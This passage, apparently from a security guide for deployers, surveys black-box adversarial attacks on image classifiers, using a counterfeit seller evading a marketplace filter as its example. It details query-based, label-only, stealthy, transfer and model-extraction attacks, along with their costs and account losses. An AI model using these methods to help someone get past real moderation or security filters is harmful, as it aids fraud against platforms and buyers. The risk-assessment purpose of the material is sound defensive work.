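- **Resizing.** Original photographs are usually larger than the network's input. An attacker who works at the network's own size has fewer values to search and is using information that the service may not disclose.
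- **Invalid values.** A local model will process colour values below 0 or above 255, which an image service rejects. The Bandits attack did not remove them.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues ran Square Attack, Bandits and SimBA, a simple baseline, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They attacked both local models and cloud interfaces, limiting changes to each photograph to 0.05 under the maximum norm and queries to 1,000 per photograph. Square Attack succeeded less often and needed more queries through the cloud interface, and Bandits had a significantly lower success rate there. SimBA succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting and usually ran out of queries.

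Resizing was especially damaging to the Bandits attack. A simple bilinear resize calculates each new pixel from at most four old ones. If a service shrinks a photograph from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224, it uses at most 200,704 of the million original pixels. The remaining pixels, at least 79.9% of the original, have no effect on the score, so an attacker who tests one of them measures a slope of zero.

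SimBA is of little use for comparing the two settings because it nearly always fails, which leaves little room for it to get worse. Wu and colleagues describe DeepAPI, a server they built that runs three standard networks, and they name no commercial service as a target. Their results are therefore good evidence about encoding and resizing, but not about a vendor's monitoring or rate limits. An attacker could probably regain some of the lost effectiveness by guessing the network's input size, since 224 and 299 pixels are common.

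Ilyas and colleagues had already attacked a live service in 2018, altering a photograph of skiers so that Google Cloud Vision labelled it a dog. The service didn't publish its full list of labels, and it returned a varying number of labels for each image, with scores that weren't probabilities. The researchers demonstrated the attack on one picture, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, twice what they used in the laboratory, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would work.

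*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence Systems in Application Deployments* (Leonteva, 2025) extended the comparison between remote and local models to language models. Some language models return a probability for each token, which is roughly a word or part of one.

### What an attack costs

Wu and colleagues give a price of about $1 per 1,000 requests for a cloud service and a response time of 0.5 to 2 seconds. A local model on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries a second. The table applies their figures to the query counts above, assuming the attacker sends one query at a time.

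| Attack on one photograph | Queries | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack on ResNet-50, average | 73 | $0.07 | 37 seconds to 2.4 minutes |
| The limit set by Wu and colleagues | 1,000 | $1 | 8 to 33 minutes |
| Random directions, targeted, median | 11,550 | $11.55 | 1.6 to 6.4 hours |
| The same with only the top score, median | 49,624 | $49.62 | 7 to 28 hours |
| One full gradient at 224 by 224 pixels | 301,056 | $301 | 1.7 to 7 days |

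Apart from the 1,000-query limit and the full gradient, these counts come from local models, so an attack on a real service would probably cost more. If Square Attack needed ten times as many queries, the seller would still pay only 73 cents per photograph and wait between 6 and 24 minutes. An attack that costs $1 a try and succeeds 5% of the time, as SimBA did, costs about $20 for each photograph that gets through, because the seller also pays for failed attempts. Even $20 is little to someone selling fake handbags for hundreds of dollars each, so a deployer shouldn't rely on the fee to deter the seller.

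Prices matter more to researchers. Testing 1,000 photographs with 1,000 queries each costs $1,000 and takes 6 to 23 days if the queries run one after another. This helps explain why so few people test live services. Some services charge more. Clarifai's detector of explicit images cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, or about $2,400 for a million, according to Ilyas and colleagues.

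Wu and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can shorten the wait by sending queries in parallel. The attacker can work on several photographs at once, which requires no change to the method, or send several queries about the same photograph. The second way suits attacks that use random directions, because all 50 trial images for one estimate can be sent together. Square Attack would need to be redesigned to do this, because each new square depends on the result of the last.

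### Explanations that return gradients

A vendor may offer an explanation feature so that staff can see why the filter flagged a photograph. One common type, the saliency map, shows how strongly each pixel affects the score. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so an attacker who can see the map doesn't need the model's weights to compute that gradient.

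An explanation that returns the unprocessed gradient for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, whereas a score is one number per query. One such explanation replaces the 301,056 queries of the finite-difference method and is more accurate. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent would take 20 queries and cost 2 cents if the vendor charged the same for explanations as for scores. With finite differences, the same attack would take about six million queries and cost $6,000. A vendor whose explanations allowed this attack could still truthfully tell a buyer that the weights never leave its servers.

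Explanations also give away the model itself. The small classifier's weights are easy to read from the gradient of its score. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, show that converting the score to a probability f(x) doesn't protect them:

w = ∇f(x) / [f(x) · (1 − f(x))]

For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the service would return a probability of 0.599 and a gradient of (0.192, −0.120, 0.072). Dividing the gradient by 0.599 × 0.401 = 0.240 gives the classifier's weights, (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). For a classifier of this kind with 784 pixels and no constant, one query that returns a score and a gradient reveals as much about the weights as 784 queries that return only scores.

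Milli and colleagues also prove that an attacker can use gradients to reconstruct a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. As long as the same units are active, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When one unit switches on or off, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution. The attacker takes two inputs with different gradients and repeatedly halves the distance between them until only one switch remains. The difference between the two gradients then reveals that unit's weights except for their sign, which the attacker works out in a second stage. The number of queries depends on the number of hidden units but not on the number of pixels. With scores alone, the attacker would need roughly that many queries multiplied by the number of pixels.

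For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the scores and the gradients. A copy of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits needed 10 queries with gradients to reach 95% accuracy, and 1,000 with scores alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same design needed 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

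Returning gradients can make an attack much cheaper, even if it remains expensive. MEGEX, an attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe, copies a model without using any of its training data. It reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries that returned gradients, while the version using only predictions needed 20 million. At $1 per 1,000 queries, that is $2,500 instead of $20,000. They point out that because the attack still needs so many queries, the result does not mean that every service offering gradient explanations is cheap to exploit.

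Vendors often process the gradient before showing it, which may or may not make attacks harder. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at several noisy versions of the input to make the map easier to read. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients for copying a model. In MEGEX, processed gradients were useful on two simpler datasets but less so on CIFAR-10. A map that shows only the size of each effect omits the signs, which the sign method needs. For the small classifier, such a map would give (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), and the attacker would still have to find out which way to move each feature. He could do that with a few score queries, starting with the feature that matters most.

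### Other kinds of explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision. Lenders might use one to tell a rejected applicant what to change. The same explanation can give an attacker an input that evades the classifier. If he submits (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) to the small classifier and asks for the nearest input that passes under the maximum norm, the service would return (0.25, 0.45, 0.15), which has a score of exactly zero. Following the advice may actually make an honest applicant a better risk, but a seller who follows it only disguises a handbag that is still fake.

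Counterfactuals also reveal where the model switches from one answer to another. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack that used 1,000 queries to copy a model trained on Adult, a standard table of personal records. The copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases. Another attack recovered decision trees exactly. The fewer queries an attack needs, the harder it is for a deployer to spot the attacker from traffic.

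Two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. They don't need the gradient, but they show an attacker which features to test first. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, an attacker used this guidance to closely copy a simple medical classifier with 100 queries. Each explanation can require the vendor to run the model many times, so the attacker's request count understates how much information he receives.

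The same study found that LIME and SHAP explanations of individual pixels were too uninformative to help in attacks on image models. A product that highlights whole regions could still help the seller of counterfeits. If the filter highlights a handbag's clasp as the reason for its decision, he can photograph the bag from the other side.

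## Interfaces that return only a decision

If the image filter returns only "counterfeit" or "genuine", the seller of counterfeits can't tell which changes to his photograph help, because most of them leave the answer at "counterfeit". The answer changes only when the picture crosses the decision boundary between the two answers. He therefore starts on the other side of the boundary, with a picture the filter already accepts, such as a photograph of a genuine handbag, and gradually turns it into his own photograph while checking that the filter still accepts it.

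### Finding the boundary by halving

The three-feature classifier, s = 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.3c − 0.02, shows how much labels can reveal. Suppose the attacker knows that the input (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) passes and that the classifier flags the same input with b lowered to 0. Somewhere between the two values of b, the answer changes. He tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats:

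1. b = 0.3 passes, so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.3.
2. The classifier flags b = 0.15, so the boundary lies between 0.15 and 0.3.
3. The classifier flags b = 0.225, so the boundary lies between 0.225 and 0.3.
4. b = 0.2625 passes, so the boundary lies between 0.225 and 0.2625.

Ten halvings shrink the interval to 1/1,024 of its original length, here about 0.0006. Searching along a and c in the same way gives two more boundary points:

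| Feature changed | Value that passes | Value that the classifier flags | Boundary | Distance from the passing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 1 | 0.325 | +0.225 |
| b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| c | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

The larger a feature's weight, the less the feature has to move before the answer changes. The weights are therefore in the proportion 1/0.225 to −1/0.36 to 1/0.6, or 0.8 to −0.5 to 0.3. With ten halvings per feature, each distance is accurate to about 0.4% or better. The attacker can't learn the actual size of the weights from labels, because doubling all of them and the constant would leave every decision unchanged. He doesn't need the size, because the three points fix the plane that separates flagged inputs from passing ones. From that plane he can work out the evasive input (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), as he could with four scores.

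The three searches take 30 queries. The attacker also needs one query for the passing input and one or two for each feature, since he doesn't know which way to move it. The total is 34 to 37. A worse starting point would require more queries. For example, if he starts from the flagged input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), lowering c to zero still leaves a score of 0.28, so he would find no boundary in that direction. If a classifier flags almost everything, he may need many guesses to find any input that passes.

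*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) explains why labels can replace scores. For a linear classifier, an input's distance to the boundary rises and falls with its score, and is exactly proportional to the score when measured along a fixed direction. An attacker can therefore recover the score, up to a constant factor, with about ten queries. For neural networks, this holds only approximately.

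### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

Searching one feature at a time would take about 1.5 million queries for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which changes all the pixels at once. An untargeted attack starts from random pixels that the model already misclassifies, and a targeted one starts from any picture of the chosen class. Each step combines a random move that keeps the distance to the original photograph the same with a small move towards the original. The attacker keeps the result only if the model still gives the answer he wants.

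The final changes were about as small as those of attacks with full access. On 250 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, their median squared size was a third larger than that of the best of three full-access attacks, and less than half that of another. Brendel and colleagues also applied the method to two commercial models from Clarifai, one of which recognised brands. The method's weakness was that it needed more than 100,000 queries to produce reliably small changes, which would cost more than $100 per photograph at $1 per 1,000 requests.

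Boundary Attack learns almost nothing from the moves it rejects. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses rejections to estimate the direction of the boundary:

1. Halve the line between the current image and the original photograph until the image sits just on the accepted side of the boundary.
2. Send B copies of this image, each with a different small random change uᵢ. Set zᵢ to 1 if the model still gives the wanted answer and to −1 if it doesn't.
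3. Calculate v = (1/B) · Σ zᵢuᵢ, which points away from the boundary into the accepted region.
4. Move the image in the direction of v, halving the step until the model accepts the result.
5. Repeat from step 1.

At the boundary point (0.1, 0.24, 0.2) of the small classifier, small moves in the directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1) all raise the score. The classifier flags all three, so each z is −1, and the average of the directions multiplied by their z values is (−1, 0.33, −0.33). The sizes are wrong, but the signs are correct, so the attacker can reduce the score by lowering a, raising b and lowering c. For photographs, the number of trial images per round, B, starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The attacker can send each round's trial images together.

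Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. The table gives the median Euclidean distance between the altered image and the original:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong answer | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong answer | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen wrong answer | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
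| HopSkipJump, chosen wrong answer | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 10, spread evenly over the photograph, would shift each colour value by between 6 and 7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. HopSkipJump reaches that distance after about 1,000 queries when any wrong answer will do. When the attacker needs a particular answer, 1,000 queries leave a change of about 47 steps per value, which is easy to see. A targeted attack with full access reached a distance of 0.96, which targeted HopSkipJump could not match within 25,000 queries.

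Later attacks need even fewer queries. RayS, from 2020, considers only changes that shift every colour value by the same amount, up or down. It reverses the shift inside a rectangle, sends one query to check whether the image still evades the model, and measures the new distance to the boundary only if it does. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that RayS needed 328 queries to reach a median change of 8/255 on a ResNet-50, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591. At $1 per 1,000 queries, 328 queries cost about 33 cents.

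*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports results for CGBA, a 2023 attack that looks for small Euclidean changes by searching along circular arcs instead of straight lines. On one network, CGBA reached a median distance of 1.21, compared with 2.24 for HopSkipJump on the same query budget, which allows roughly 6,700 queries if the model flags half of them. *ADBA* (2024) needs fewer queries to compare two directions because it uses an approximate boundary instead of measuring the exact distance along each. It outperformed four leading label-only attacks in its tests on six ImageNet models.

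Query counts for the same attack differ between papers. Debenedetti and colleagues needed 1,752 queries to reach a distance of 10 with HopSkipJump and 4,555 with Boundary Attack. In the table above, HopSkipJump was below 10 after 1,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was above 30 after 5,000. The count evidently depends on the starting image and the settings, so a buyer shouldn't rely on any one figure for how many queries an attack needs.

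### What withholding the scores achieves

The small classifier suggests that withholding scores multiplies the number of queries by about ten. For larger models, the effect depends on which scores the service would otherwise have returned. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks on an interface that returned only the top answer and its confidence, with a limit of 100,000 queries. They compared three attacks:

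- the method that Ilyas and colleagues had designed for this kind of interface
- their own adaptation of Square Attack
- SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores the confidence value

The adapted Square Attack did much better than the older method as the number of queries grew. SignFlip used less information but still outperformed the adapted attack over most of the query range.

An attacker can always ignore a confidence score, so an interface that returns the top score can't be safer than one that returns only the label. In this test, removing the top score would have gained a deployer little, because the most successful attack didn't use it. The score may still be useful to attackers, since Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for interfaces that return it, and they expect that better attacks will exploit the extra information.

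The difficulty arises only in targeted attacks, where both top-score methods must start from a picture of the chosen class and shrink the change from there. The older method's rule for when to shrink the change worked badly with Square Attack, so the researchers had to replace it with one that adjusts after repeated failures. Methods this early in development are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with a top score.

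Withholding the full set of scores makes a much clearer difference, reducing success at 10,000 queries from almost 100% to about 20%.

If a filter's only possible answers are "counterfeit" and "genuine", returning the top score reveals both scores. For example, if it returns "counterfeit, 0.93", the probability of "genuine" is 0.07. A vendor who offers to return "only the top score" of such a filter is therefore offering a full score interface. The top score is also enough for most score-based untargeted attacks on a model with many possible answers, because they need only the correct answer's score, and the correct answer stays on top until the attack succeeds.

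Privacy research has also tested defences that alter confidence scores without changing labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested one of these, MemGuard, against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. MemGuard protected against attacks that used the scores, but had almost no effect on an attack that used labels to measure distances to the decision boundary, partly with HopSkipJump. The experiment did not measure evasion, but label-only evasion attacks use the same distance measurements.

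### When a flagged query costs an account

A service that charges for each request makes every query equally expensive, whatever the answer. An online shop that screens its sellers' photographs does not. A seller can post hundreds of acceptable pictures without trouble, but the shop may suspend his account after a few rejected ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of an attack on a security filter. They propose:

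cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost when the filter flags the input. They ran existing attacks on ImageNet and counted a query as flagged whenever the model gave the answer the attacker wanted to avoid:

| Attack | Median change reached | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
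| HopSkipJump | Euclidean, 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half the queries are flagged in every case. Halving uses few queries, but about half of them land on the wrong side of the boundary. The researchers compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker who wants to avoid flagged queries can likewise start from an accepted image and change it in small steps until the filter first flags it.

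In the search along b, the attacker could divide the range from 0.6 to 0 into 1,024 steps, which gives the same precision as ten halvings. With two eggs, he could take strides of 32 steps until the first flagged query, then go back one stride and continue in single steps. The last two columns set c₀ at 1:

| Search along b | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost if c_flagged = 10 | Cost if c_flagged = 1,000 |
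|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | 5 | 60 | 5,010 |
| Strides, then single steps | 27 | 2 | 47 | 2,027 |
| Single steps only | 615 | 1 | 625 | 1,615 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into existing attacks. Their version of RayS also stops measuring once it finds a clear improvement, which often avoids a flagged query. On three benchmarks, it needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach a median change of 8/255. That was less than half as many as the original RayS, and between a seventh and a seventeenth as many as HopSkipJump. However, it sent 2 to 3.5 times as many unflagged queries as the original RayS. On ImageNet, a variant with two stages of steps needed 44% fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones.

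Avoiding flagged queries required many more extra queries when the attack sought small Euclidean changes. HopSkipJump gets over 90% of its information from random trials near the boundary, and small steps can't make those trials safer. The researchers replaced the trials with distance measurements, which reduced flagged queries on ImageNet by about a third but multiplied unflagged queries by more than 1,400. The attacker sends over a million extra queries to avoid roughly 340 flagged ones, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,000 times as much as an unflagged one. The researchers estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real cost ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000.

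They also attacked a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 pictures. The filter rated each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a rating of 4 or 5 as flagged. To reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable, the attacks needed:

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts, at seven flagged queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
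| Stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The original attack uses fewer total queries but needs about twice as many accounts. The account numbers are hypothetical, because the commercial service didn't penalise flagged pictures. The researchers took the figure of seven from Facebook, which at that point blocks a user from posting for one day, so a patient attacker might manage with fewer accounts. The test also showed that the attacker can't measure small improvements, because image files store colour values in whole steps of 1/255, much coarser than the steps these attacks normally take.

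Salmani and colleagues object that stealthy attacks are designed without regard to the number of unflagged queries. On X, formerly Twitter, a user can post 2,400 times a day. They calculate that an attacker might lose ten accounts to 100 flagged queries, while the million unflagged queries that accompany them would require about 400 accounts if he opened a new one each time he reached the daily limit. If he instead used a single account and waited for the limit to reset each day, the attack would take more than a year.

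Their method adjusts to any cost ratio. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the method tests a point a tenth of the way into the interval (0.54 in the search along b) instead of halfway. It also moves the random trials further into the accepted region, so the filter flags fewer of them, and gives the flagged ones more weight in the average. With a ratio of 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, enough for only about 500 ordinary HopSkipJump queries, these changes reduced the median distance from 23.72 to 12.28 on one network. At ratios of 2 and 5, the gains were small.

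These counts do not account for stateful detection, which could catch an attacker even if the filter flagged few of his queries. Counting flagged queries does, however, change the comparison with score-based attacks. Square Attack starts from the photograph that the filter rejects, so every query before the successful one is flagged. It averages 73 queries on a ResNet-50, of which 72 would be flagged, and these would use up 11 accounts at seven flagged queries per account. Stealthy RayS, which uses only labels and was limited to a smaller change to the image, needed 103 flagged queries on the same type of network, or 15 accounts.

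## Attacks that need few queries or none

At seven flagged pictures per account, the seller of counterfeits would lose at least 11 accounts for each photograph if he used the query attacks on a ResNet-50. With a transfer attack, he may lose none. He alters the photograph on his own computer until a surrogate model misclassifies it, then uploads it and hopes the filter misclassifies it too. The deployer sees one upload, or a few if the first attempts fail.

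Let f be the filter and f′ the surrogate. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes the attacker as solving the full-access problem with f′ in place of f. The attack works if f also misclassifies the altered input x + δ. This can happen even when the two models have very different architectures, as long as they perform the same task.

### Why one model's mistakes carry over

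Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that pushes one model towards a wrong answer tends to push the others the same way. The similarity is only partial. In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) say transfer fails because models have different decision boundaries and represent the same picture differently in their internal layers.

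The three-feature classifier, s = 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.3c − 0.02, shows both success and failure. Suppose the attacker has three surrogates, each with one sign wrong. He runs the sign method on each with a budget of 0.3, starting from the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), and keeps every feature between 0 and 1:

| Surrogate's weights | Altered input | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, −0.4, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.10 |
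| (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0, 0.1) | 0.17 |
| (−0.1, −0.6, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.40 |
| Average of the three: (0.40, −0.30, 0.23) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.08 |

None of the surrogates works alone, but the average of the group, which attackers call an ensemble, has all three signs right and produces the same evasive input as full access. Averaging helps because the surrogates make different mistakes. If all three had the wrong sign for c, their average would too.

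For neural networks, the attacker usually averages the models' losses or outputs instead of their weights. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) looks for altered images where every surrogate's loss is high and fairly flat, and where the best attacks on the separate surrogates nearly coincide. It calls these images common weaknesses. Flatness helps because the target's loss will be slightly shifted from the surrogates', and a small shift barely weakens the attack where the loss is nearly constant.

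### Raising the odds with one surrogate

An attacker with a single surrogate has to avoid exploiting its peculiarities, much as a developer tries to stop a model from memorising its training data. Suya and colleagues group the methods by which part of the attack they change:

- **Input augmentation.** The attacker resizes, shifts or otherwise varies the picture before calculating each gradient, so that the final change does not depend on one exact alignment of pixels.
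- **Gradient stabilisation.** He combines each gradient with those from earlier steps or neighbouring positions. The version that carries over earlier steps is called momentum.
- **A different loss.** He tries to disrupt the surrogate's internal features instead of its final answer, on the theory that different models share more of the former.
- **A better surrogate.** He changes the surrogate's architecture or training, for example by stopping the training early or using adversarial training.

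Papers normally compare these methods after the same number of steps, usually 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues object that a real attacker cares about elapsed time. They ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201 network, first for 100 steps instead of the 40 used in an earlier paper, and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with input augmentation, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both ran for the same number of steps. But it was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both ran for the same time. Given enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, a more elaborate attack.

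A seller who runs one of these attacks cannot easily tell when to stop. In the same tests, the altered pictures fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising long afterwards. The loss on the surrogates is not a reliable guide either. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 network, success peaked after about ten steps, although that loss kept growing. The seller can run the attack for several different lengths and upload more than one version, but each failure may count against his account.

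High success rates also depend on easy test conditions. Suya and colleagues report that almost all the attacks reach nearly 100% success against ordinary models when the perturbation budget is large enough, but success can fall below 60% when the budget is halved to 8/255. They also cite evidence that success drops significantly when the surrogate's training data does not resemble the target's. Many experiments train both models on ImageNet, whereas the seller has probably never seen the handbag images used to train the vendor's model.

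### How much the choice of surrogate matters

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at NeurIPS, tested how far published results depend on convenient surrogates. It compared 15 attacks on 11 target models. Eight were published ensemble methods that had used between 3 and 20 surrogates in their original papers. Most such methods also query the target a few times and use the answers to refine the attack, for example by giving more weight to the surrogates that seem to resemble the target.

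The 17 settings in *TransferBench* cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and vary the relation between surrogates and target. Attacks transferred well when the surrogates came from the target's own family of architectures, but success fell sharply when they came from other families. Robust targets were harder still, and Brau and colleagues describe attacks on them as an open problem. They conclude that most of the gains earlier papers reported come from similarity between the models rather than the design of the algorithms.

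Using queries to refine the attack never beat the simplest baseline, which weights every surrogate equally. Attackers did better when they used queries only to check whether an attempt had worked. A label-only interface is enough for the seller to do this by uploading a few differently prepared photographs and seeing which ones stay up.

A few queries may be more useful for choosing the surrogate. *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) found that a transfer attack can perform far worse than a query attack if the attacker picks the surrogate at random. Its method, FiT, sends a few preliminary queries to the target and selects the most suitable available surrogate. The paper reports that FiT is highly effective.

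Surrogates can also make a score-based attack much cheaper. Suya and colleagues gave an attacker four surrogates and a target that returned every score. Their hybrid attack first tries the pictures prepared on the surrogates, and then runs Square Attack on those that fail to transfer:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, which uses the surrogates to guide its queries | 97.7% | 1,242 |
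| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

At $1 per 1,000 queries, reducing the average from 2,317 queries to 117 lowers the average price from $2.32 to 12 cents. This drop to about a twentieth suggests that most pictures transferred at once and only a small minority needed the full search. It fits the *TransferBench* result that the saving comes from good surrogates, with queries as a fallback. A deployer who tests a vendor's filter only against attacks that don't use a surrogate will therefore overestimate what an attack costs.

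### A guarantee and its conditions

None of these methods promises success on a particular photograph. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, combine a surrogate with a mathematical guarantee. Their method works on one photograph at a time and needs only labels, though it can also use scores:

1. Take 10,000 random images and pick the 299 closest to the photograph. Ask the target to label them, and train a small surrogate on these answers and the target's answer for the photograph.
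2. Use the surrogate's gradients to find an altered photograph that fools it, within a search radius r of the original under the maximum norm.
3. Send the altered photograph to the target. If the target makes the same mistake, stop.
4. If it doesn't, add the altered photograph and the target's answer to the training data. Shrink the search region around the failed attempt, retrain the surrogate and go back to step 2.

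Each new search region extends 0.99 times the distance between the last two attempts, so the regions keep getting smaller. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The surrogate reproduces every answer in its training data, with its top score ahead of the next by more than 2m.
- Its scores change by at most γ per unit of distance.
- The attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round.

From the first two it follows that the surrogate cannot change its answer within a distance of m/γ of any picture it has learned. Every failed attempt becomes such a picture, and the next attempt has to lie close to it. Eventually the search region is so small that it contains no mistake for the attacker to find. That would contradict the third assumption, so the method must have fooled the target by then. The latest possible round, k, is the first for which:

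r · 0.99ᵏ ≤ m/γ

Chistyakova and Pautov use r = 0.125. If m were 0.1 and γ were 10, values chosen only for illustration, k would be 252. Their experiments allow roughly 500 queries per photograph, and the first step uses 300, so the bound would exceed the remaining 200.

The guarantee depends heavily on the third assumption. If the target is robust within the radius, no photograph altered within that radius can fool it, and the attack on the surrogate must eventually fail. The guarantee therefore does not mean that an attacker can fool any model. Chistyakova and Pautov argue that a suitable surrogate can satisfy the assumptions and that an attacker can check them in practice, but they say future work should relax the third.

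They tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs per model. With labels only, all the attacks in this table succeeded every time with about 500 queries, and they differed in the average size of the change under the maximum norm:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract And Conquer | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| GeoDA, which uses the geometry of the boundary | 0.180 | 0.190 |
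| HopSkipJump | 0.361 | 0.563 |

A change of 0.153 is 39 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, about five times the usual budget of 8. It also exceeds the stated radius of 0.125, so at least some of the altered photographs lie outside the region the guarantee covers.

When the attacker could see the model's scores, Contract And Conquer again succeeded every time, while Square Attack fooled the vision transformer on only 26% of photographs within 500 queries. The comparison is less informative for the ResNet-50. Square Attack succeeded 98% of the time with changes of 0.25, against an average of 0.122 for Contract And Conquer, but Square Attack always makes the largest change allowed. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, it fooled another ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05 and an average of 73 queries. Contract And Conquer also has to retrain its surrogate every round, for 100 passes through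 the data, and a query count doesn't include that computing time.

### Copying a model through its answers

The surrogate in *Contract And Conquer* only has to imitate the target near one photograph. In model extraction, by contrast, the attacker queries the target to try to build a copy that can be used on any input, and has full access to that copy.

An evasion attacker doesn't need as good a copy of the target model as someone who wants to steal the product. Suya and colleagues point out that the copy needs to share the target's weak points, which they consider easier than matching all its predictions. Just learning the target's architecture family can help, because the attacker can then choose a surrogate from the same family.

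Extraction is straightforward if the attacker has plenty of suitable data. He sends his pictures to the target and trains a model on them, using the target's outputs as labels. Without such data, he can train a generator, a second network trained to produce the inputs that reveal most about the target. DiSGUIDE, one such attack, needs at least four million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10, according to Suya and colleagues, which would cost $4,000 at $1 per 1,000 queries. A seller who could evade the filter directly with 328 label-only queries per photograph would have to disguise more than 12,000 photographs before extraction became cheaper, even if the copy worked perfectly. The calculation changes if he loses accounts when pictures are flagged, or if the model is simpler than an image classifier.

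Spam filters can be much simpler to copy. In the Proofpoint case, researchers at Silent Break Security trained a copy of an email filter on scores that the product wrote into message headers. The official US vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), confirms that an attacker could build a "copy-cat" classifier from these scores and use it to write malicious emails that the filter would rate favourably. It lists versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019 as affected. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter gave each word a numerical score and marked an email as spam if the total was too low. The researchers could therefore use a copy to find which words to add and which to avoid.

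INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10. A buyer who checks only a product's high-severity vulnerabilities would miss it.

Removing the scores does not prevent this kind of copying. Eykholt and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector. The researchers assumed a cloud service that receives a list of a file's features and answers only "malicious" or "benign". They collected files of both kinds, labelled them with the detector's answers and trained a proxy model on them. Files that they altered to fool the proxy also evaded the detector. Because the service accepted features extracted on the user's own computer, an attacker could collect answers without uploading the malware.

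### Recovering the exact parameters

A trained copy only approximates the target, but an attacker could compute the three-feature classifier's exact weights from four scores, or use labels to locate its boundary as precisely as they wished. Researchers have extended both results to neural networks built from ReLU units. Milli and colleagues showed that the change in the gradient when a unit switches on or off reveals that unit's weights, apart from their sign. An attacker who receives exact scores instead of gradients can measure the slope on either side of the switch.

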